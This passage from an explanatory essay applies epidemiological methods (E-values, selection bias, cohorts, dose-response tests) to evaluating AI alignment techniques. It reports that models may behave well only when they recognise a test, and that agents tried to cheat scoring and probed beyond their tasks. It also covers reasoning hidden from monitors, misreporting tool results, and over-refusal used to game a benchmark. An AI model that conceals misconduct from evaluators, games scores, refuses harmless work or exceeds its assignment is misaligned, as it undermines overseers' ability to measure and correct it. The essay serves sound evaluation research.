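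If $a$ and $b$ are both 10.73, $B$ is only 5.63, and smokers would still have at least 1.91 times the risk for some other reason. To find how strong the gene must be to explain the whole association, set $a$ and $b$ to the same value $x$ and set $B$ equal to the observed ratio $RR$. Then $x^2 - 2RR\,x + RR = 0$, and the relevant solution is

$$x = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) named this quantity the E-value. If an unmeasured confounder is linked equally strongly to the treatment and the outcome, the E-value is the smallest strength of those links that could explain away the effect. For smoking it is 20.95. The derivation above uses a confounder that people either have or lack, but Ding and VanderWeele proved the same bound for confounders of any kind, including several acting together.

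For a treatment that reduces risk, researchers first invert the ratio. The invented technique's ratio of 0.05 becomes 20, so its E-value is $20 + \sqrt{20 \times 19}$, or about 39.5. VanderWeele and Ding recommend repeating the calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, which is 7.4 here after inversion and gives an E-value of about 14.

A more statistically significant result can have a lower E-value. VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings about breastfeeding, which was associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia (p < 0.001) and half the odds of ovarian cancer in the mother (p = 0.006). The leukaemia result is less likely to be due to chance, but its E-value is 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer, so a weaker confounder could explain it.

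An E-value of 39.5 overstates how safe the invented before-and-after comparison is from confounding. The formula sets the confounder's two links to equal strength, but the better training data went into every run of the new version and none of the old one, so $a$ is infinite and $B$ equals $b$. The data would therefore need to cut misconduct only 20-fold, rather than 39.5-fold, to explain the whole difference. Other improvements could also account for part of the drop. The better data alone would have reduced the rate from 80 to 30, a factor of 2.7, and three independent changes of that size would together reduce it by a factor of 19. A ratio of 20 between two versions of a model is therefore much weaker evidence than a ratio of 20 between two groups of patients. Comparing the model with a matched copy removes this problem, whatever the size of the effect.

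### Objections to the E-value

Blum, Tan and Ioannidis examined how researchers use E-values, and *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) discusses their findings. Only 34 of 87 articles named a specific unmeasured confounder, and 33 gave the E-value for the main estimate but not for the confidence interval. Researchers may also calculate an E-value only when they expect it to be reassuringly large.

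VanderWeele and Mathur accept most of this. They want journals to require some such analysis in every observational study that aims to show causation, which would make selective reporting harder. They point out that 52 of the 69 comparison articles, which did not use E-values, did not discuss unmeasured confounding. They decline to set a threshold for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on the subject and on what the researchers have already adjusted for. Instead, they suggest comparing the E-value with the strength of measured confounders. They concede that when several confounders are missing, even a large E-value may provide little evidence of causation.

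The same comparison would be useful for alignment techniques. If developers published how much the rate of misconduct varies with routine changes to training data and rewards, readers could judge whether a 20-fold fall is outside the usual range. The ratio of 10 comes from medicine, and without such figures readers cannot tell whether it applies here.

*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) raises the more basic objection that an E-value is a threshold, whereas researchers want to know how probable it is that confounding exceeds it. The paper proposes calculating that probability. *The impossible confounder* makes a similar calculation for covid-19 vaccines, in a case where vaccinated people had 0.08 times the risk of the unvaccinated. Even when the analysis allowed for confounders up to 20 times as common among the vaccinated and able to cut the risk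 of disease to a thousandth, the probability that one could explain the result was 3.9%. Calculating such a probability requires someone to choose beforehand how likely confounders of each strength are, which is easier for vaccines than for a new way of training a model.

VanderWeele and Ding warn that the E-value covers only confounding. Measurement error, missing data and selective choices about what to study or report can all produce a large ratio even without confounding.

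### Large effects often shrink

Selection is the most likely of these to mislead people about a spectacular result. The mother's kiss had a ratio of 1,440 in one child, but doctors tend to notice and report successes. Glasziou and colleagues looked for a series of patients and found one in which the technique worked in 15 of 19 children. They considered this enough to recommend it without a randomised trial, although it sometimes fails.

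In *Empirical evaluation of very large treatment effects of medical interventions* (2012), Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis used trials from Cochrane reviews to examine whether very large effects across medicine shrink as more trials are added. They counted an effect as very large if it was statistically significant and had an odds ratio of at least 5 in either direction. (The odds ratio is close to the rate ratio when the outcome is rare.) When the first trial of a treatment found an effect that large, adding the later trials made it smaller in 90% of cases, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. Most of these effects were probably real, since 4.20 is still large, but the first estimates were far too high.

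Small trials explain much of the shrinkage. The typical first trial with a very large effect had recorded only 18 events, such as deaths or recoveries. With so few events, luck can make a moderately beneficial treatment look spectacular, and trials in which luck went the other way never enter the list of very large effects. Very large effects on survival are rarer still. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* (Powell, Olivier and Prasad, 2022) reports that Pereira's team found just one treatment with a large effect on mortality in more than 80,000 comparisons.

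Powell and colleagues wrote about dostarlimab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. Doctors gave it to patients with a type of rectal cancer whose cells cannot repair certain errors in their DNA. The tumour disappeared on every standard test in all of the first 12 patients, and none had needed chemotherapy, radiotherapy or surgery. A randomised trial would give some patients the usual treatment, which is much harsher. But 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and a tumour that disappears can return.

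Some doctors think trials are unnecessary in such cases. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, argue that a control group adds nothing when its outcome is already certain. Almost everyone with untreated ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm, dies within a short time, so every patient whom a defibrillator revives is evidence that it works. (One of the three is affiliated with ZOLL, which makes defibrillators.)

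Powell and colleagues reply, in effect, that people are poor judges of which treatments belong in that class. They cite a review of 35 medical practices that authors had compared to a parachute. Researchers had already tested 22 of these in randomised trials, and only six had positive results. In an early trial of imatinib, a leukaemia drug, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients, and researchers still ran large randomised trials. For dostarlimab, Powell and colleagues propose a compromise in which patients would be randomly assigned to it or to one of two similar drugs. The trial would compare the best of the three with the older treatment, surgery and chemoradiotherapy, only if relapses on all three passed a limit fixed in advance.

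The early result held up in rectal cancer. By 2025 the original study's team had reported complete responses in all 49 patients who had finished treatment. But among patients with the same DNA-repair fault in tumours of other organs, 35 of 54 had a complete response. The drug's effect was real and very large, but it depended on where the tumour was.

Semrau and colleagues' argument applies only when people know what would have happened without the treatment. Alignment researchers seldom know that in advance, but they can usually test a matched copy, so they have less excuse than doctors for relying on effect size alone.

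### When AI agents search for the treatment

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the search for remedies to ten known faults, which produced some very large effects under unusually good controls. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again.

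The score came from three to five public tests of the fault. For each test, the team calculated the share of the possible improvement, from the original model's score to a perfect score, that the method achieved. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model's score on every test to score above zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the team rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

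Closing 82% of the gap leaves 18% of the original shortfall. If a perfect score means no misconduct, this corresponds to a rate ratio of 1/0.18, or 5.6. The same conversion is only approximate for all ten faults, because each figure combines several tests, some of which do not count simple failures.

| Fault | Methods proposed | Gap closed by the best | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 25 |
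| Deception | 163 | 82% | 5.6 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | 4.8 |
| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | 3.0 |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 2.5 |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | 2.3 |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 1.7 |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | 1.6 |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 1.4 |

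Only the result for reward hacking passes Glasziou's threshold of 10. Falling short of the threshold matters less here than in a drug study without a control group, because the researchers compared each model with itself before training and changed nothing else, so even a modest ratio can be convincing. Extra training of just any kind probably would not have produced the gains either, since some of the methods the agents tried made the model worse.

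Choosing the best of many attempts inflates the result, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. A typical test in the study had around 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and selection could inflate the best score on a single test by about 9 points. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because the methods faced the same questions and had to do well on several tests. It cannot account for a gain as large as the one on deception, but it could account for a noticeable part of the gain on sycophancy.

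The agents tried to exploit this weakness. A monitoring system and a later review caught 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The method that the team reported for each fault was never one of these 39.

A fair estimate requires a test that played no part in choosing the winner. For each of ten faults, Chen and colleagues held back one benchmark that the agents never knew about. The top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods had done nothing. The team then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods and applied the chosen ones to other models, 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains persisted.

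They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model generates scenarios to provoke misconduct and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (worst). Nobody had used these audits to select a method for the ten main results. In three-turn conversations, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7. Those falls are 86% and 28% of the way to 1, the safest possible score. On the tests that the agents had been trying to improve, the two improvements had been almost equal, at 79% and 82%. The scales are not strictly comparable, but most of the apparent improvement in deception did not show up in the Petri audits.

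Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods for these two faults. The middle-ranked method did as well as the winner on deception, and on prompt injection it achieved an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with the winner's 6.6. We would expect this if much of the winner's lead came from luck or from being suited to the particular tests, but the team leaves the explanation open because there were only four methods per fault.

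Selection distorts comparisons with people even more. Anthropic's summary reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human researchers closed 20%. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs. The second averages every human proposal, and the human researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a score. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic and Chen's team both decline to treat the results as a direct comparison.

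### A real effect on the wrong thing

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents try to improve a model's score on a single benchmark. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on one test of prompt injection, but only 2.0% on a second test of the same fault, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). The improvement on the first test was too large to be luck, and the training had certainly caused it, but the model had learned something about that test and very little about resisting hidden instructions. The team had better results when the agents had to improve scores on several different tests at once.

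In another experiment, agents worked on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. One group of methods closed 95.2% of the gap, equivalent to a ratio of about 21, slightly larger than the invented developer's. The team had already rejected these methods because the models had begun refusing harmless requests too. The worst such model in the experiment answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%. The methods that passed this check closed 43.1% of the gap. Such a large effect was a warning sign here, because refusing nearly everything is the easiest way to get an almost perfect score. A model that had learned to recognise tests could also score that well.

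Large effects can also fail to carry over to bigger models. In an attempt at a production-grade system, Claude Sonnet 5 agents tried more than 50 training datasets on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best dataset closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering all ten faults, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. But the agents had used that audit to choose the best dataset, so the 65% has not been checked independently, unlike the results for the smaller models.

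An earlier Anthropic project shows why the check matters. Nine automated researchers looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Methods were scored by the share of the performance gap they recovered, with 1 meaning that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. On tasks that the automated researchers had not worked on, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but 0.47 in coding. The Decoder reported that the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the approach in production.

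## Do test results show how a model behaves in use?

In a well-run drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who has received the drug. This precaution, called blinding, keeps their expectations from affecting the results. Patients usually know that they are in a trial, but this seldom matters much because they can't change outcomes such as tumour size by trying. A model that detects a test, however, can behave well just until the test ends, so tests of AI models also need a kind of blinding that keeps the model from detecting that it is being tested.

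When a model can tell it is being tested (evaluation awareness), the test is no longer blind, even if the model has no plan to deceive. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples close to the test reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate audits. The model may have learned to behave well in scenarios like those in the test and learned little else.

### How recognition can imitate an effect

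Suppose a model takes a prohibited action in a share $m$ of the runs that it does not recognise as tests, and always behaves well in the runs that it does recognise. If it recognises a share $r$ of the test runs, the rate of misconduct in the test is

$$(1-r)\,m$$

Let $m$ be 8% throughout, and suppose the invented developer's model recognised no tests before training with the technique and 95% of them afterwards. The formula then gives the developer's results of 80 prohibited actions in 1,000 runs before the training and 4 after it. Those 4 are 8% of the 50 runs that the trained model doesn't recognise as tests. In use there are no tests to recognise, so the model takes the prohibited action about 80 times in 1,000 both before and after the training, despite the twentyfold fall in the tests.

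A technique may also improve real behaviour and increase recognition at the same time. If it multiplies $m$ by $k$ and raises the recognised share from $r_0$ to $r_1$, the rate ratio in the tests is

$$k \times \frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0}$$

while the rate ratio in use is simply $k$. A test ratio of 0.05 could come from a technique that cut real misconduct twentyfold and left recognition alone. It could equally come from one that cut real misconduct fourfold and raised recognition from zero to 80%, or from one that did nothing except raise recognition to 95%. The test scores cannot tell these apart.

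The developer's E-value of 39.5 does not rule out this problem, because E-values address only confounders, and here the technique itself causes the model to recognize the test. Comparing the model with a matched copy does not help either, because the copy lacks both the technique and the recognition. Doctors would face a similar problem if they diagnosed an infection only by its fever and then tested a drug that lowers fever.

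Researchers can look separately at the runs that the model did not recognise as tests. In the invented case, there are 50 of these after training, with 4 prohibited actions, so the rate is still 8%. But researchers need to know which runs the model recognised. They can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, which shows only what it can detect when asked. They can also search its written reasoning for mentions of testing, which misses anything it does not write down. Another problem is that the unrecognised runs may be the ones that offered little temptation to take a prohibited action.

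### What models do when they know

The simplest way to find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 language models to play the leader of a country deciding whether to start a war, and to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost, each as either low or high, giving 32 combinations. Every model rated every combination ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the top of the prompt.

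Across the 12,800 judgments, the extra sentence lowered average willingness from 20.72 to 7.29, a fall of 13.43 points (95% interval 10.65 to 16.20). Average willingness fell for all 20 models, by at least 5.41 points. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it fell from 26.83 to 0.06.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, and there was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian casualties. A tester who recorded only the average would have seen safer answers and missed the change in how the models reached them.

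Chupilkin's experiment used a sentence to tell models they were being tested, so it does not measure how often models recognize a test unaided. The version without the sentence is also a poor sample of real use, since few heads of government ask a chatbot to rate a war out of 100. Because the sentence mentions human values, part of the fall may have occurred because the models followed a hint about the answer the user wants. Chupilkin notes that the design cannot separate the effects of the individual words.

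Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether models can recognise a test without such a hint. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulation where they worked as assistants inside an AI company. The researchers built the simulation on Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues also used, and copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

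AISI had records of its own staff's Claude Code sessions, so Souly and colleagues could compare the simulation with real use. They summarised the tasks in those records, ran the same tasks through the simulation, and asked models to pick out the simulated transcript when shown one real and one simulated. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests. The models' explanations often mentioned that these tasks were more sensitive than the real ones. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish recognition caused by an unrealistic environment, which better engineering can reduce, from recognition caused by the task itself, which may be unavoidable. They argue that the second kind need not invalidate a test if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be just as likely to treat them as tests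 there. This argument works well for common tasks but is less reassuring for a rare chance to do great harm, which a model may encounter many times in tests before it encounters a real one.

The team found no sabotage by any of the four models. In its written output, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason before answering. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%. By the formula above, recognition at these rates would hide little more than a third of any misconduct, so it could not by itself reduce a substantial rate to zero, although recognition that the models never put into words could. The team could not read GPT-5's reasoning at all.

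Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable guide. AI systems are now typically monitored by other AI systems that read their actions and reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that some models can solve quite hard problems without writing out the steps, and that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but it gave no figures for how often this happens in real use.

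Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test. This matters for decisions about releasing models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, points out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie these decisions to the results of such tests.

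### Replaying real conversations

If models recognise artificial tests, developers can test them on real conversations instead. OpenAI published results from its version of this method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how it works. The team takes conversations that people had with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders measure how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misconduct, and the team uses those rates as its forecast of the model's behaviour after release. Once the model is released, the same graders assess real conversations with it to check the forecast.

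The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The results therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

The team registered its first predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the model was in use but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team found two errors in the figures for the methods it was comparing against. Both errors had made Deployment Simulation look better by comparison, and the team corrected them in the published results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

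The easiest thing to predict is whether a given kind of misconduct will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method uses "challenging prompts", real conversations chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Deployment Simulation and the challenging prompts were both used to predict changes in nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, 27 changes in all. Deployment Simulation got the direction right for 20 and the challenging prompts for 16. Of the 13 changes that were at least 1.5-fold, Deployment Simulation got 12 right and the challenging prompts got 7, which is close to guessing.

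An even simpler method, assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this method in 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better overall on the measure that the team had registered. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, Deployment Simulation was more accurate in 8. Developers most want to know about these categories, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones will change that much.

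OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The figures for six of the 20 categories, given as incidents per 100,000 replies, show how much the forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied in quality.

| Kind of misconduct | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
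|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst error was in the forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it tripled, making the forecast too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can currently rely on the method.

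The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which kept user requests the same, and large discrepancies remained. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because developers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

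The method's only success at finding a new fault also involved calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated search of the simulated conversations would have found the behaviour before the model's release. But the fault was fairly common, and a single case is weak evidence of how many others the search would catch.

The team measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. Separate copies of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that this was an alignment test, and for any reasoning about oversight, which the team calls metagaming.

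| Measure | Real use | Deployment Simulation | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20% to 26.80% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% to 76.03% |

The judges also identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming, mostly by obvious signs like exam-style questions. If a model behaved well whenever it could tell that a transcript looked like a test, it would hide all its misconduct in the traditional alignment tests. It would hide only about 5% in both Deployment Simulation and real use, so the forecast would be barely affected.

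However, these are averages over hundreds of thousands of mostly ordinary conversations. The few that give a model a serious opportunity for harm may still look suspicious to it, as the sabotage scenarios did to the models in AISI's study. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it will miss misconduct that develops over a long exchange.

Agents are harder to simulate because what they do depends on files, websites and programs that change. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. The OpenAI team replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, with another model imitating the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the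 time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot read its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44-fold with WildChat. The WildChat estimates are still accurate enough for an outsider to notice large changes in common misconduct.

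### Following agents as epidemiologists follow patients

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, apply the cohort design of the prospective smoking studies to AI agents. They enrolled 200 agents built on nine models and gave each the same 18 data-analysis tasks, for a total of 3,600 task runs.

The exposure was "curiosity", meaning that an agent opened a file in its task folder that the task did not need. The agents had enough information to identify the unnecessary files but had no instructions to open or avoid them. The outcome was "probing", meaning that an agent went beyond its assignment, for example by looking outside the folder. Curiosity occurred in 23% of tasks and probing in 18%.

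An agent that had already been curious during a task had 1.96 times the odds of going on to probe as one that had never been curious (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) This figure allows for differences in model, task, and how far the agent had got. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would prevent about a quarter of the probing.

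The adjustments deal with some obvious confounders, such as a model that is prone to both behaviours, but others remain. An agent that runs into a confusing result may open every file within reach and then look further afield, so the confusion would cause both behaviours. The agents also kept notebooks from one task to the next, so two agents built on the same model could develop different habits. A general habit of exploring would tend to appear first as curiosity and later as probing, even if neither caused the other. The lower end of the interval is so close to 1 that a confounder would not need to be strong to bring it down to no effect. By the E-value formula, a risk ratio of about 1.4 between the confounder and each behaviour could be enough.

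Jiang and Colditz acknowledge that they cannot rule out unmeasured confounding. They chose not to instruct agents to be curious, because that would measure obedience. But researchers could randomly leave the unnecessary files out of half the folders and see whether probing falls. This experiment would answer the causal question much better than further statistical adjustment, and nobody could have run an equivalent one with cigarettes.

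In the study's second cohort, 106 agents each attempted 20 tasks. Agents that had checked their data more often on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next answer wrong, with an odds ratio of 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98) for each standard deviation of checking. When two agents built on the same model were given the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. A single run of each model would therefore be a poor guide to how it performs, even on the tasks in the study.

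Both cohorts worked in an artificial environment, so the frequencies are not those of agents in ordinary use. The design does provide a denominator, however. Incident reports show that something can happen, but Jiang and Colditz note that such reports cannot provide a rate or a valid comparison without a defined population at risk. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) adds that incident databases contain only failures visible enough for someone to report. It proposes recording routine professional use of AI in eight standard fields, including the AI's recommendation, how well the evidence supports it and whether the expert overrode it. The proposal still needs testing at scale.

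Researchers could also follow a cohort of agents in real use and compare those trained with an alignment technique to those trained without it. But customers who choose the more cautious version would probably give it different work, so any difference in behavior might come from the work rather than the technique.

### Comparing one release with the next

Developers can compare misconduct in use before and after the release that introduced the technique. This comparison uses real rather than simulated behaviour. It can show whether users now encounter less misconduct, but not whether the technique is the reason, because a new release usually brings many other changes to the model's training.

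In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour in use as a function of the model, the surrounding software and instructions, and the context, including the users and their tasks. These factors can interact. In their experiment, the same instructions for helping users verify answers raised one model's score to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. A technique that works well in one product may therefore do little in another.

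In the OpenAI data, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misconduct varied more over the life of a single model than between one model and its successor. Some of that variation may come from changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model) or from other adjustments made after release. By choosing which months to compare, a developer could find an improvement even if the model had not changed.

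Comparing successive models on the same simulated test removes the differences between users but brings back evaluation awareness. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against real people who had no part in the test. One incident is not enough to estimate a rate, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often eight models attempted a similar unauthorised act (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 had the highest rate, at 60%. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, had a rate of 0.3%, and the later Opus 5.5 made no attempts.

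This is a 200-fold fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute it to better alignment, because Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that the task might be an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. By the formula above, recognition could explain the whole fall only if Mythos 5.1 recognised about 99.5% of the scenarios as tests, so some real improvement seems likely. But if it recognised 80% of them, recognition would still account for a factor of about five, and the model's written reasoning may not reveal the true share.

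Models can also behave worse in a simulation because they think nothing in it is real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the act in 32% of runs, and in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning fabricated results. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such misconduct as important evidence, partly because some models also state during real use that they are in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects an alignment test deserves less weight.

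A developer could avoid most of these problems by combining replayed conversations with a matched copy. Suppose it replays the same 200,000 real conversations through a model trained with the technique and a copy trained without it. Both models then get the same users and surrounding software, with few signs of a test. If misconduct occurs 200 times without the technique and 100 times with it, the rate ratio is 0.5, with a 95% interval of about 0.39 to 0.64. This would be good evidence that the technique roughly halves that kind of misconduct in replies to users like these.

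If the counts were 8 and 4, the ratio would again be 0.5, but the interval would run from about 0.15 to 1.66, so the technique might be making matters worse. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

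## Does more of a technique produce more of its effect?

In the study of doctors that Hill cited, lung cancer killed light, moderate and heavy smokers at about 8, 20 and 32 times the rate of non-smokers. This gradient is harder to explain away than a single difference between smokers and non-smokers, because any other cause would also have to increase with the amount smoked.

Fisher suggested that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. Suppose smoking is harmless, the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 40, and no non-smoker carries it. If the gene only made people more likely to take up smoking, light and heavy smokers would carry it equally often and die at the same rate. 18% of the lightest smokers, 48% of the middle group and 81% of the heaviest would have to carry it to produce the doctors' death rates. Confounders sometimes follow the dose this closely, as smoking partly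 did with coffee drinking, but most do not.

Alignment researchers choose how much of a technique each model gets, so no hidden factor determines the dose. Finding that larger doses produce larger effects is still useful because it helps rule out luck in training. Two models trained in the same way can behave differently by chance, and a single comparison with an untreated copy might show only this chance variation. Chance is much less likely to make the effect increase with the dose across four or five models.

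### Choosing a dose

The dose of an alignment technique could be the number of training examples, the number of training steps, the share of pretraining text about well-behaved AI, or the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Changing one of these often changes another, so researchers have to find out which one matters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and found that the number of different comparisons mattered rather than the number of steps. Going once through four times as much data improved the results substantially, while going through the same data four times instead of once did not improve them.

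A good dose experiment extends the matched-copy comparison to several doses, adding neutral text so that every model gets the same total amount of training. It needs a zero dose and at least three others, ideally with several models at each dose.

Experiments that vary the dose should also keep its timing fixed. Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read) of documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining, and after later training the model chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time. When they added about a tenth as much at the end of pretraining, the rate was 15.2%. An experiment that increased the dose by starting earlier couldn't separate the effect of the amount from the effect of the timing.

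### Testing for a trend

Suppose the hypothetical developer trains four copies of its model on the same general data but with different numbers of examples from the new technique, then tests each copy 1,000 times.

| Examples of the technique | Prohibited actions | Expected if dose made no difference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| 2,500 | 52 | 40 | +12 |
| 5,000 | 24 | 40 | −16 |
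| 10,000 | 4 | 40 | −36 |

The Cochran–Armitage test multiplies each difference by its dose and adds up the results. Write $x_i$ for the doses in units of 2,500 examples (0, 1, 2 and 4), $r_i$ for the counts, $n$ for the 1,000 runs at each dose, $N$ for the 4,000 runs in total and $\bar p$ for the overall rate, 0.04. Then

$$T = \sum x_i (r_i - n\bar p) = 12 - 32 - 144 = -164$$

If dose made no difference, $T$ would average zero, with variance

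$$\bar p(1-\bar p)\left[\sum n x_i^2 - \frac{(\sum n x_i)^2}{N}\right] = 0.04 \times 0.96 \times 8{,}750 = 336$$

The standard deviation is the square root of 336, or 18.3, so $T$ is 9.0 standard deviations below zero. A trend this strong would occur by chance less than once in 10<sup>18</sup> experiments.

The trend can be significant even without a gradient. If the counts had been 80, 4, 4 and 4, $T$ would have been 9.5 standard deviations below zero, even though doses above 2,500 examples made no further difference. The developer should therefore repeat the test without the zero dose. The actual counts of 52, 24 and 4 still give a trend of 6.4 standard deviations, while 4, 4 and 4 would give none.

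The test also treats the 4,000 runs as independent, although they come from only four trained models. If training the same model again could shift its rate by several points, the evidence for a gradient is four numbers, which would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. With two models at each dose, the probability that every model would do better than every model at a lower dose by chance is 1 in 2,520.

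### Varying the amount of alignment text

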